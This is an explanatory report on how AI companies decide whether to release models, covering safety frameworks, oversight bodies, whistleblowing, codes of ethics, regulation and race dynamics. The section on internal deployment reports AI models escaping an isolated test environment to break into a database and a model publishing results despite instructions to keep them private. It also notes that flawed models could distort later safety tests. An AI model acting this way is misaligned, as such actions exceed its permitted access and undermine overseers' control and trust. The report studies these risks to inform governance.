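# How leadership, culture, codes and law steer release decisions at AI companies

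## Who decides on a release, and what can influence them

A release decision is an AI company's decision to make a model available to people outside the company, whether to everyone, to selected users or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can run and alter). The main question is whether the model is safe enough. Someone could use one of the most capable models to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or the model could do damage on its own while pursuing a task. Tests before release give only partial evidence about these risks, so someone has to weigh that evidence.

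Company staff weigh whether to release a model under rules that their own company wrote. These rules usually take the form of a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies that published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such documents share, including a timetable for tests, conditions for halting development, and some form of oversight.

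### OpenAI: a group recommends, the chief executive decides

Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out who does what at each step. OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but in November the company still named the same two oversight bodies.

The process starts when OpenAI plans to deploy a new frontier model, meaning one at the edge of what AI can currently do, or changes an existing model so much that the old test results no longer hold. Staff test for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. For each, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines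 severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI calls the finding a holistic judgement on all the evidence, not only the test scores, so persuasion can influence the process from the first step.

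For a model that has reached a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It maps each way in which harm could come about to the safeguards against it, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the risk left over. SAG then has three options:

- recommend deployment;
- ask for more testing of the safeguards;
- find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones, or different conditions for the deployment.

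SAG's recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release and accepts whatever risk remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which determines whether to accept it. SAG contributes to both, but the executive makes the final decision on whether to accept the risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasons, so its finding should be on record even if an executive overrides it.

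The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the chief executive. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the chief executive does not need the committee's consent before a release, so this check works only if the committee learns of a problem in time and chooses to step in.

A company can revisit its decision after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, commits the company to recording why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press, and response teams then look for the cause and contain the damage. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own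 servers, but releasing weights is the hardest kind of release to correct because the company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

### Anthropic: two approvals and an outside trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a second person a share in the decision. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. The officer also reviews major contracts and receives reports that the company may be breaking the policy.

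The main document in this process is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis. Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic (2026) describes as independent of management and investors, with trustees who hold no equity in the company.

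The board and the Trust usually hear of a decision after the executives have made it. The one exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, in which case both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

On paper, the RSO has a stronger position than SAG because the RSO approves decisions, while SAG only advises on them. How much stronger depends on how freely the officer can disagree with the chief executive, and the policy gives the officer no fixed term or stated protection against dismissal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi counted the veto points for executives, the board and the Trust among the parts of version 3.0 that seem to matter most, but objected that Anthropic can change the text at any time. Changes do need the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust.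 Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

### Choices between yes and no

Much of the argument inside a company is about the conditions of release. The decider can delay a release to allow time for tests or repairs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back. The decider can limit access at first to customers whose identity the company has checked, then widen it while staff watch for abuse. The company can also release the model with stronger safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding filters that block dangerous answers. Or it can keep the model for internal use only.

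A company can combine these options. In August 2026, OpenAI paused any activity with its Astra model that did not meet new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The middle options make it easier for someone with a concern to be heard, because a researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing is asking the chief executive to give up far less than one who asks for cancellation. The same options can also weaken a warning. OpenAI wants SAG's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and none of the group's three options is a plain recommendation never to release the model. A member who believes that no safeguard would be enough has to argue for that view within a procedure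 designed to find one.

### Why internal deployment is also a safety decision

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, may be less cautious than it sounds, as two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 show. In one, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, an unreleased model posted its results on the public internet despite an instruction to keep them private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that the public had no access to the versions involved.

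Part of the danger comes from what a model can access. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can connect it to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Researchers also work with versions that lack the usual refusals, which a malicious insider or a thief could exploit.

A slower danger is that a flawed model could distort the tests that inform later release decisions, because models now write much of the code at AI companies (over 80% at Anthropic, Transformer reported in July) and help monitor the models that come after them.

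Both companies have therefore moved some of their checks earlier. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, though it says only that SAG "may" review the findings. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. By the time a company decides whether to release a model, its staff may have relied on it for months, and the company has already taken some of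 the risk.

### Five ways of influencing the decision

Five approaches can make the person who decides on a release take safety more seriously. They differ in how formal they are and in whether the pressure comes from inside or outside the company.

| Approach | What it is | Informal to formal | Inside to outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader example | What managers and executives visibly do, reward and give up when safety and speed conflict | Informal | Inside |
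| Consultation | Asking staff or outside experts for their judgement before the decision | Anything from a quick question to a required review | Mostly inside; partly outside when the company invites experts |
| Protected objection | Letting people raise concerns without suffering for it | Semi-formal: a written channel, whose use depends on trust | Starts inside; can end with an authority or the public |
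| Codes | Written statements of how a company or a person should act | Formal in wording, with weak or strong enforcement | Inside if the company writes them; outside if a profession does |
| Law | Duties that a state imposes and can enforce | Most formal | Outside |

Leaders set an example through actions their staff can see. Transformer reported that when OpenAI took a popular internal model offline after the second incident, one employee publicly welcomed the step because it slowed the company's own work. Episodes like this contribute to a company's safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how people treat risk when nobody is checking whether they follow the rules.

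Consultation can be a formal step, as when OpenAI's process calls for SAG's opinion, but the decider is still free to ignore the advice. Protected objection covers speaking up, which means raising a concern with someone inside the organisation who could act on it, and whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel that may lead to a regulator or the public. The protection is against retaliation, including dismissal and quiet exclusion from projects. Anthropic, for example, promises staff anonymous reporting and at least one recipient who does not answer to the RSO.

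A safety framework is easily confused with a code of conduct, but it applies to the company rather than to individuals. If OpenAI released a model at the High threshold without adequate safeguards, the company would have broken its framework, but no particular engineer would have. A code of conduct might oblige an engineer to refuse to sign a test report they believe to be misleading, or to report a danger that their manager has dismissed. The difference matters most when a chief executive overrules SAG, which OpenAI's framework permits. The framework allows employees to raise concerns about violations but does not require them to, as a code of conduct could.

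Law is the most external of the five influences, but much of its content starts inside the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that Californian law requires.

### What it means for an approach to work

An approach works if concerns about a release reach whoever decides on it and change the decision when they should, even when a delay would hurt the company.

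At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate decides on a release, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. An evaluator who notices something odd is several steps away from these people, and the concern can sound less serious each time someone summarises it for the next reader.

The test includes the words "when it should" because not every delay is a success. Some concerns are mistaken, and the people involved would soon lose respect for a process that stopped a release for every one of those. To apply the test, an observer has to judge whether the concern was sound on the evidence available at the time, and what the decider would have done if no one had raised it.

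The most demanding condition is that caution involve some sacrifice, because an observer can learn little from caution that requires none. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, on what the new requirements meant for staff whose training runs fell short: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads." Rivals add to the pressure. OpenAI's rules let it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

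Outsiders seldom observe all three conditions in one case. OpenAI commits to publishing test results and its reasons for a major deployment, with redactions, but does not list SAG's recommendation among the things it will publish. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the chief executive followed the group or overruled it. A concern that succeeds early may leave no public trace if the model is released three weeks late and nobody outside knows why. Concerns that fail are more likely to surface, through resignations, leaks or lawsuits, while companies have a strong incentive to announce pauses that reflect well on them. The public record is therefore biased in both directions, and nobody knows by how much. Even less is public about internal deployment. Companies can file their risk reports privately with the state of California, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy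 group, told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside" what they contain.

Some outside assessors now have closer access, within limits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may examine unreleased models, source code and training data and talk to the researchers responsible, but they are assigned to assess models and safeguards, not how executives reach decisions. Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. The restriction matters because an assessor would be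 most likely to learn through these conversations that a warning had stopped one level below the chief executive.

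## Theories of why each approach should work or fail

A danger in a release can go unaddressed because nobody mentions it, or because the person who hears about it has too much to lose by acting. Psychologists have mostly studied what leads staff to notice a danger and speak up, while economists have mostly studied what the decision-maker stands to lose by acting, which depends on what a rival company does.

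### What staff learn by watching leaders

Brown, Treviño and Harrison (2005), in *Ethical leadership*, use social learning to explain how leaders' example influences staff. Social learning is the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea that people learn by watching what others do and what happens to them afterwards. Staff watch leaders closely because leaders have status and control rewards. They also learn from how colleagues are treated, so an engineer who sees a colleague treated badly for raising a concern can learn that concerns are unwelcome.

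A leader's example works only if staff believe in it and notice it. Brown and colleagues argue that honesty, fairness and apparent unselfishness make a leader credible to employees who may be cynical about ethical announcements. They add that private virtue may not be enough, because employees can miss it amid talk of financial results. A chief executive who delays a launch over a safety worry but blames an engineering problem reduces the risk from that launch but teaches staff nothing about safety. Leaders also have to reward good conduct and discipline bad conduct. If a leader praises caution at a company meeting and then promotes the manager who shipped fastest, staff will learn that speed is rewarded.

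A later review, also called *Ethical Leadership*, draws on signalling theory, which explains how people infer hidden qualities from visible actions. An action is most informative when someone without the quality would struggle to copy it. Because giving up a launch date costs money, it is better evidence of an executive's commitment to safety than a speech.

Ethical leadership might not make an AI company more cautious about releases. Brown and colleagues define it as showing and promoting "normatively appropriate" conduct, and they deliberately leave that phrase vague because standards vary with context. Some AI executives may sincerely believe that falling behind a less careful rival is more dangerous than releasing quickly. Staff could then learn from an honest, fair and consistent leader that a fast release is the responsible choice.

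In surveys, Brown and colleagues found that employees who rated their leader as more ethical were more willing to report problems to management. That fits the theory, although employees who already feel safe speaking up may rate their leaders more generously.

### Written rules and the "real rules"

In 2003, Ann Tenbrunsel, Kristin Smith-Crowe and Elizabeth Umphress proposed a broader account called "ethical infrastructure". *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions* (Koetz and Hudson, 2025) describes how it works. An organisation has formal systems, such as codes, procedures and sanctions, and informal ones, such as how colleagues behave, who gets promoted and which rules managers enforce. People want their colleagues to accept them, so they treat the informal signals as the real rules and interpret the code accordingly. A code that tells evaluators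 to report every anomaly will have little effect in a team where those who do so lose their place on the next project.

A later paper that the same three researchers co-wrote with others points the other way. *The Ethics “Fix”* (Smith-Crowe, Tenbrunsel and colleagues, 2015) found that formal systems affected deception most where there was strong informal pressure to do wrong, and had little effect elsewhere. The study covered 974 employees of for-profit organisations, according to a summary of the same title by the research group Ethical Systems. This pattern may be because rules have little to correct where colleagues already behave well.

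Koetz and Hudson offer a way to reconcile the two, arguing that when colleagues behave badly, a clear code and strong punishment can restrain people only in combination. Their experiment on accepting gifts from suppliers supported this, and punishment without a clear rule could make matters worse. At an AI company, a code that only asks staff to "take safety seriously" would be a poor basis for disciplining an evaluator who approved a flawed test, because colleagues might conclude that the company punishes bad luck.

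*Blind forces*, a review of research on ethical infrastructure, suggests that people who see their organisation's formal system as strong may make fewer excuses for plainly selfish acts but more for other questionable behaviour, because they want to think well of themselves and save mental effort. An evaluator whose model has passed every test in the safety framework might stop asking about dangers that no test covers.

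### When a penalty becomes a price

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case where a small penalty increased the behaviour it was meant to deter. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

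Late arrivals at those six centres roughly doubled, from an average of 8 a week per centre to 16 while the fine was in force. They did not fall when the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The four centres without a fine saw no noticeable change.

Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they came late too often. For all they knew, the centre might exclude their child. The fine gave them reason to believe that paying was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the centre removed the fine.

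Another explanation is that a penalty changes how people see a decision. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) found that weak sanctions produced less cooperation than none, and that sanctions led participants to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. Economists call this crowding out because the penalty displaces the moral motive.

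If crowding out is the cause, the effect of a fine should depend on whether people see the payment as a punishment or a purchase. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task and let them break the agreement, which left a partner with extra work. A fine payable to the partner made selfish participants more reliable and considerate ones less so, leaving average performance unchanged. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could see it as compensation, considerate participants complied more.

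Fines can still be useful. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that a very large fine might well have stopped the lateness. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, published by IZA World of Labor, reports that later research has found that crowding out depends on the circumstances and that incentives often succeed. The effect also may not carry over to AI companies at the same strength, because the parents spent their own money and answered to their own consciences, while executives spend the company's money and share responsibility for the decision.

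### How consultation can lose a warning

Consultation could help because the people who know about a flaw are often not the ones who decide whether to release. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company.

Five reviewers examine a model that has a serious flaw. Each has a 0.4 chance of noticing it and, if they notice it, a 0.5 chance of mentioning it, so each has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of raising the flaw. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which leaves a chance of about 0.67 that at least one of them raises it.

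Now suppose the leader opens the meeting by saying that the model looks ready, and the probability that a reviewer who sees a flaw will mention it falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Each reviewer now raises it with probability 0.08, and the chance that anyone does drops to 34%, even though the reviewers know as much as before. To get back to 67%, the company would need fourteen reviewers.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice flaws independently of each other, but they may have trained in the same field, read the same test report and used the same tools. In the extreme case, either all five notice the flaw or none does. The chance that someone raises it is then about 39%, even if the leader says nothing, and adding reviewers cannot increase it beyond 40%. If they also follow each other in deciding whether to speak, so that all of them do or none does, the chance falls to 20%, the same as with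 a single reviewer.

A company can respond by collecting written opinions before the leader gives a view, and by choosing reviewers who are likely to miss different things. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends an independent audit function, isolated from peer pressure, that can challenge decisions. Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms. If five reviewers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly seeing a flaw in a sound model, and each mentioned it half the time, at least one would raise a mistaken concern in about 12% of reviews of sound models.

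### One person's choice to object

The 0.5 in the example stands for a decision that each reviewer has to make. In a simple model, a person objects if

p × V > q × C

where p is the chance that objecting changes the decision, V is how much the person values that change, q is the chance of retaliation and C is what retaliation would cost them.

Suppose a person thinks an objection has a 0.1 chance (p) of changing the decision and values that change at 100 (V). They also see a 0.6 chance (q) of retaliation and put the harm from it at 20 (C). The expected benefit of objecting is 10 and the expected harm is 12, so the person stays silent. Halving the chance of retaliation cuts the expected harm to 6, and the person speaks. Raising p to 0.15 would also be enough. But protection from retaliation does little for people who think nobody will listen. If p is only 0.01, the expected benefit is 1, so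 the person stays silent even when the expected harm falls to 6.

The value of 0.6 for q has some basis in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), where between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and fear of it discouraged people in over 40% of the cases. But the sample includes only people whose reports became known cases, so the risk may be much lower for an engineer who takes a worry to a manager and gets a sensible answer.

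The approaches change different terms:

| Approach | Chance of changing the decision (p) | Value of changing it (V) | Chance of retaliation (q) | Cost of retaliation (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader example | Rises if leaders have acted on earlier concerns | May rise if staff adopt the leader's priorities | Falls if earlier objectors have done well | Little effect |
| Consultation | Rises if the question comes before the decision | Little effect | Falls, because management asked | Little effect |
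| Protected objection | Rises if the channel reaches someone who can overrule the manager | Little effect | Falls with anonymity or a credible ban on retaliation | Falls with legal or financial help |
| Codes | Rises if the recipient has a duty to respond | May rise if staff see reporting as a duty | Falls if the objector can point to a rule | Little effect |
| Law | Rises if ignoring a warning could bring a penalty | Little effect, though a reward adds a separate benefit | Falls if employers expect punishment for retaliation | Falls if courts award compensation |

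*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblowers may report to a company's board or to a government body. Some statutes give them only the right to sue after retaliation, while others add a financial reward, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A right to sue mainly reduces C, but only after retaliation, when the person may already have lost a job. The same work suggests that whistleblowing may suit AI because trade secrecy and the opacity of the systems keep outsiders from seeing problems.

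The model also shows why a danger can go unreported even when many people have noticed it. If an employee expects colleagues to object, one more objection adds little, so p is small and waiting looks sensible. Each colleague can reason the same way. Employees who object together may avoid this problem, since a group is harder to ignore or punish. V can also be small relative to C, because most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to strangers, while the objector alone suffers the retaliation. V is large only for someone who cares about those strangers.

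### Two companies deciding whether to release

Suppose all of this works and the chief executive hears the warning, but a rival is about to release a similar model. Each company can release now or delay to do more safety work. The numbers, again illustrative, are the commercial value of each outcome to each company.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | 8 each | Company 2, rival 10 |
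| **Company releases** | Company 10, rival 2 | 4 each |

If the rival delays, the company gets 10 by releasing and 8 by delaying. If the rival releases, it gets 4 by releasing and 2 by delaying. Releasing is better by 2 either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 4 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

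Executives can also have a personal stake in the decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, includes a scenario in which an executive who rushes alone can expect a huge bonus, while one who delays alone may have their team drastically cut.

Goodwill inside one company does not solve the problem. If its leaders care enough to delay anyway, the rival still releases a hastily tested model to the public and gains 10. The careful company gets 2 and has less money for the next round. Leaders' example, consultation, protection for people who object, and company codes can all change what one company does, but they don't change the rival's incentives.

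A penalty for early release can change both. With a penalty of 3, a company that releases gets 7 if its rival delays and 1 if its rival releases, while a company that delays gets 8 or 2. Any penalty above 2 makes delay the best choice whatever the rival does. This assumes the company is certain to be punished. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that a regulator will catch and punish it, the penalty has to exceed 8. The law must also cover both companies, because if it covers only one, that company delays alone and gets 2.

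A penalty below 2 could be worse than none if it crowds out executives' own reluctance to take the risk. For example, with no fine, a reluctance of 2.5 would be enough to make them delay. If they treat a fine of 1 as a business expense and their reluctance shrinks to 0.5, the fine and reluctance total only 1.5, and the company releases early.

### Reasons the game may be too pessimistic

Companies release models repeatedly, so each can respond to what a rival did earlier. Suppose each company delays as long as the other does, and both release early forever after either breaks ranks. Suppose also that a company that breaks ranks gains 2 units now but loses 4 in every later round. Cooperation can then last if each company gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the present one. If a rival needs one extra round to notice, the required weight rises to 0.58, so secrecy makes restraint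 harder to sustain. A company that expects the next model to win the market permanently expects no later rounds, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading company's capability passes what safety research can handle, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits, and this risk does not fall as the gap between capability and safety research widens. The companies race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder when companies cannot see each other's capabilities.

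Their mathematics also shows when racing hurts the companies themselves. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed. Suppose two evenly matched companies start level with safety research. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their profit growth, compared with keeping pace with safety research. Once the effective disaster rate reaches that amount, racing no longer leaves them better off. If α − β is 10% a year and g is one half, the threshold is 5% a year. Racing can remain stable even above the threshold, as in the two-company table.

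The table assumes that both companies would rather delay together than release together, but executives who think the danger is small may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always unsafe earn 68 before accounting for the risk of losing everything, and two who are always safe earn 59. The pair does better by being safe only if that risk exceeds about 13%. Some disagreements about releases may therefore be about how dangerous a model is, and better evidence might settle those without any penalty.

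Reputation could also change companies' incentives. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that unsafe products can lose a company customers and invite lawsuits and regulation. They doubt that these pressures are enough for AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

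They also question the advantage of being first, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If releasing alone brought 7 instead of the 10 in the table, delay would become the best response to a rival that delays. Trust would then matter, because a company would do better by delaying if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to delay too. In the original game, trust makes no difference because releasing is the better choice even when the rival is certain to delay.

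Finally, companies may care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if companies count even some of society's losses as their own. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the risk a company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A conscientious leader may give full weight to the risk to others and still be drawn to compete for the prize, especially one who believes the world would be safer if their own company won.

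### Predictions that evidence can test

- **Leader example:** staff should raise more concerns after seeing a leader give something up for safety than after hearing a speech about it. If speeches work equally well, the social learning account is missing something.
- **Codes:** a clear code with real sanctions should change behaviour in teams with bad habits, and an unenforced code should change little there. The 2003 and 2015 accounts of ethical infrastructure differ on whether formal rules do least or most in such teams.
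- **Sanctions:** if crowding out applies to companies, some small penalties should be followed by more violations, and removing them should not restore the old behaviour. Large penalties should deter.
- **Consultation:** reviewers should report more flaws when they give their views before the leader does. Adding people with the same background should help much less than adding people with a different one.
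- **Protected objection:** safer channels should bring in more reports where staff believe that someone will act on them, and few where they don't.
- **Competition and law:** even a company with a strong safety culture should feel pressure to cut testing short when a close rival is about to release. That pressure should ease when both expect a substantial penalty, or when each can see what the other is doing.

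## Controlled experiments on codes, reminders, leaders and reporting

Surveys can show that employees with an ethical boss speak up more, but not whether the boss is the reason. A controlled experiment can, because the researcher randomly assigns people a code, a reminder or a particular leader and compares them with people who got something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in behaviour probably comes from the treatment. But the experiments lack realism, because many participants were students, the stakes were usually a grade or a few euros, and some decisions were imaginary.

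### Does a code of ethics change what developers choose?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The study recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

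All participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

Everyone then read the same 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of a dilemma, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. Seven vignettes came from ethical questions that programmers had posted online, and four from an older study of business students. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any vignette, among students or professionals. The result was the same when they counted only those students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty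 seconds on the company description.

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) cite this result in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue that ethical guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions and that the AI industry needs regulation. They may be right about regulation, but the experiment is weak evidence that codes do nothing.

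One reason is that the control group also read an ethical message, a statement about company culture. The experiment therefore could not show how either the code or the statement would compare with no message at all. If both made people more careful by the same amount, the results would look like these.

The groups were also small, with about 50 professionals in each. If half of the control group picked a given answer, the code would have had to shift that share by about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A 10-point shift would have had only about a one-in-six chance of being detected, even before the researchers corrected for testing 11 vignettes at once, which made effects harder to detect.

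A difference of ten percentage points could matter in a release review. In the earlier example of five reviewers, raising each reviewer's chance of mentioning a flaw they have noticed from 50% to 60% would raise the chance that at least one of them mentions it from 67% to 75%.

The largest gap among the professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of the control group. It is unclear whether the code caused this gap. With 11 vignettes, chance alone would produce at least one gap this convincing roughly a fifth of the time, and the students showed nothing similar (45% against 47%).

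Participants in McNamara and colleagues' study only said what they would do, and nobody at the fictional company enforced the code. Koetz and Hudson's experiment on gifts from suppliers suggested that a clear rule restrains people mainly when combined with strong punishment. If so, reading an unenforced code should change little, as McNamara and colleagues observed.

Earlier experiments had more favourable results. McNamara and colleagues list six studies, mostly of managers and business students, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

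### Knowing about a scandal

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Staff at an AI company could face a similar choice if they found a way to tune a model to pass a known safety test without making the model safer.

In the hypothetical scenario, 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) said they would write the software to evade the regulator's tests, 21 in each group. Both groups had seen ethical language from the company, each in a different form.

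After the vignettes, McNamara and colleagues asked whether participants had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time (p = .013).

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might choose better if they could connect their own decisions to notorious cases. But they did not randomly assign participants to learn about the Volkswagen case. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may see more quickly where a dilemma leads. A proper test would involve telling a random half of the participants the story. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a 2025 paper, describes a related idea for AI companies, which is to use memorable stories to engage staff who think responsible AI is not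 their concern.

Requiring people to apply an ethical method, rather than just read one, might also help. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) followed five student teams in Finland that had to use a nine-step procedure for ethical decisions during a ten-week design project. They had to present the ethical issues they found and justify what they did about them. In interviews afterwards, Vakkuri and Kemell saw more signs of responsibility, even though the students had not chosen the method themselves. But the study had no comparison group, and the students knew their teachers wanted to see ethical reasoning.

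### A reminder for machine learning engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) measured what about 400 machine learning engineers built, rather than what they said they would do. Roughly four-fifths were taking a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers hired online. Of the bootcamp participants, 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

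Each engineer had to write an algorithm that predicted people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found on a job application. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- **Control:** training data that did not represent the population fairly, with a bias against women.
- **Better data:** a representative sample.
- **Reminder:** the control group's data, with a short non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
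- **Reminder and guidance:** the same data and reminder, with a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The researchers also varied the incentives within each group. In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe two pass marks and two levels of extra credit for the students, while freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. Every reward depended on how accurate the predictions were.

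The engineers applied their algorithms to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions to check. The researchers also used pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender to test whether an algorithm treated them differently.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Better data helped directly, but one-third of its benefit came from changes in the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data worked more hours and responded more strongly to the incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more.

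The simple reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than by reducing the bias it warned about. The technical guidance had mixed results. Engineers who understood it did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. Apart from the one-third share, the published summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say whether a reminder is more than an easy first step.

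The engineers also had an incentive to follow the reminder, which evaluators at an AI company would often lack. The researchers scored every algorithm on a representative population, so an engineer who corrected the bias could expect a better grade or a prize. An evaluator who takes a safety reminder seriously may find a problem that delays a launch, annoys colleagues and earns no reward.

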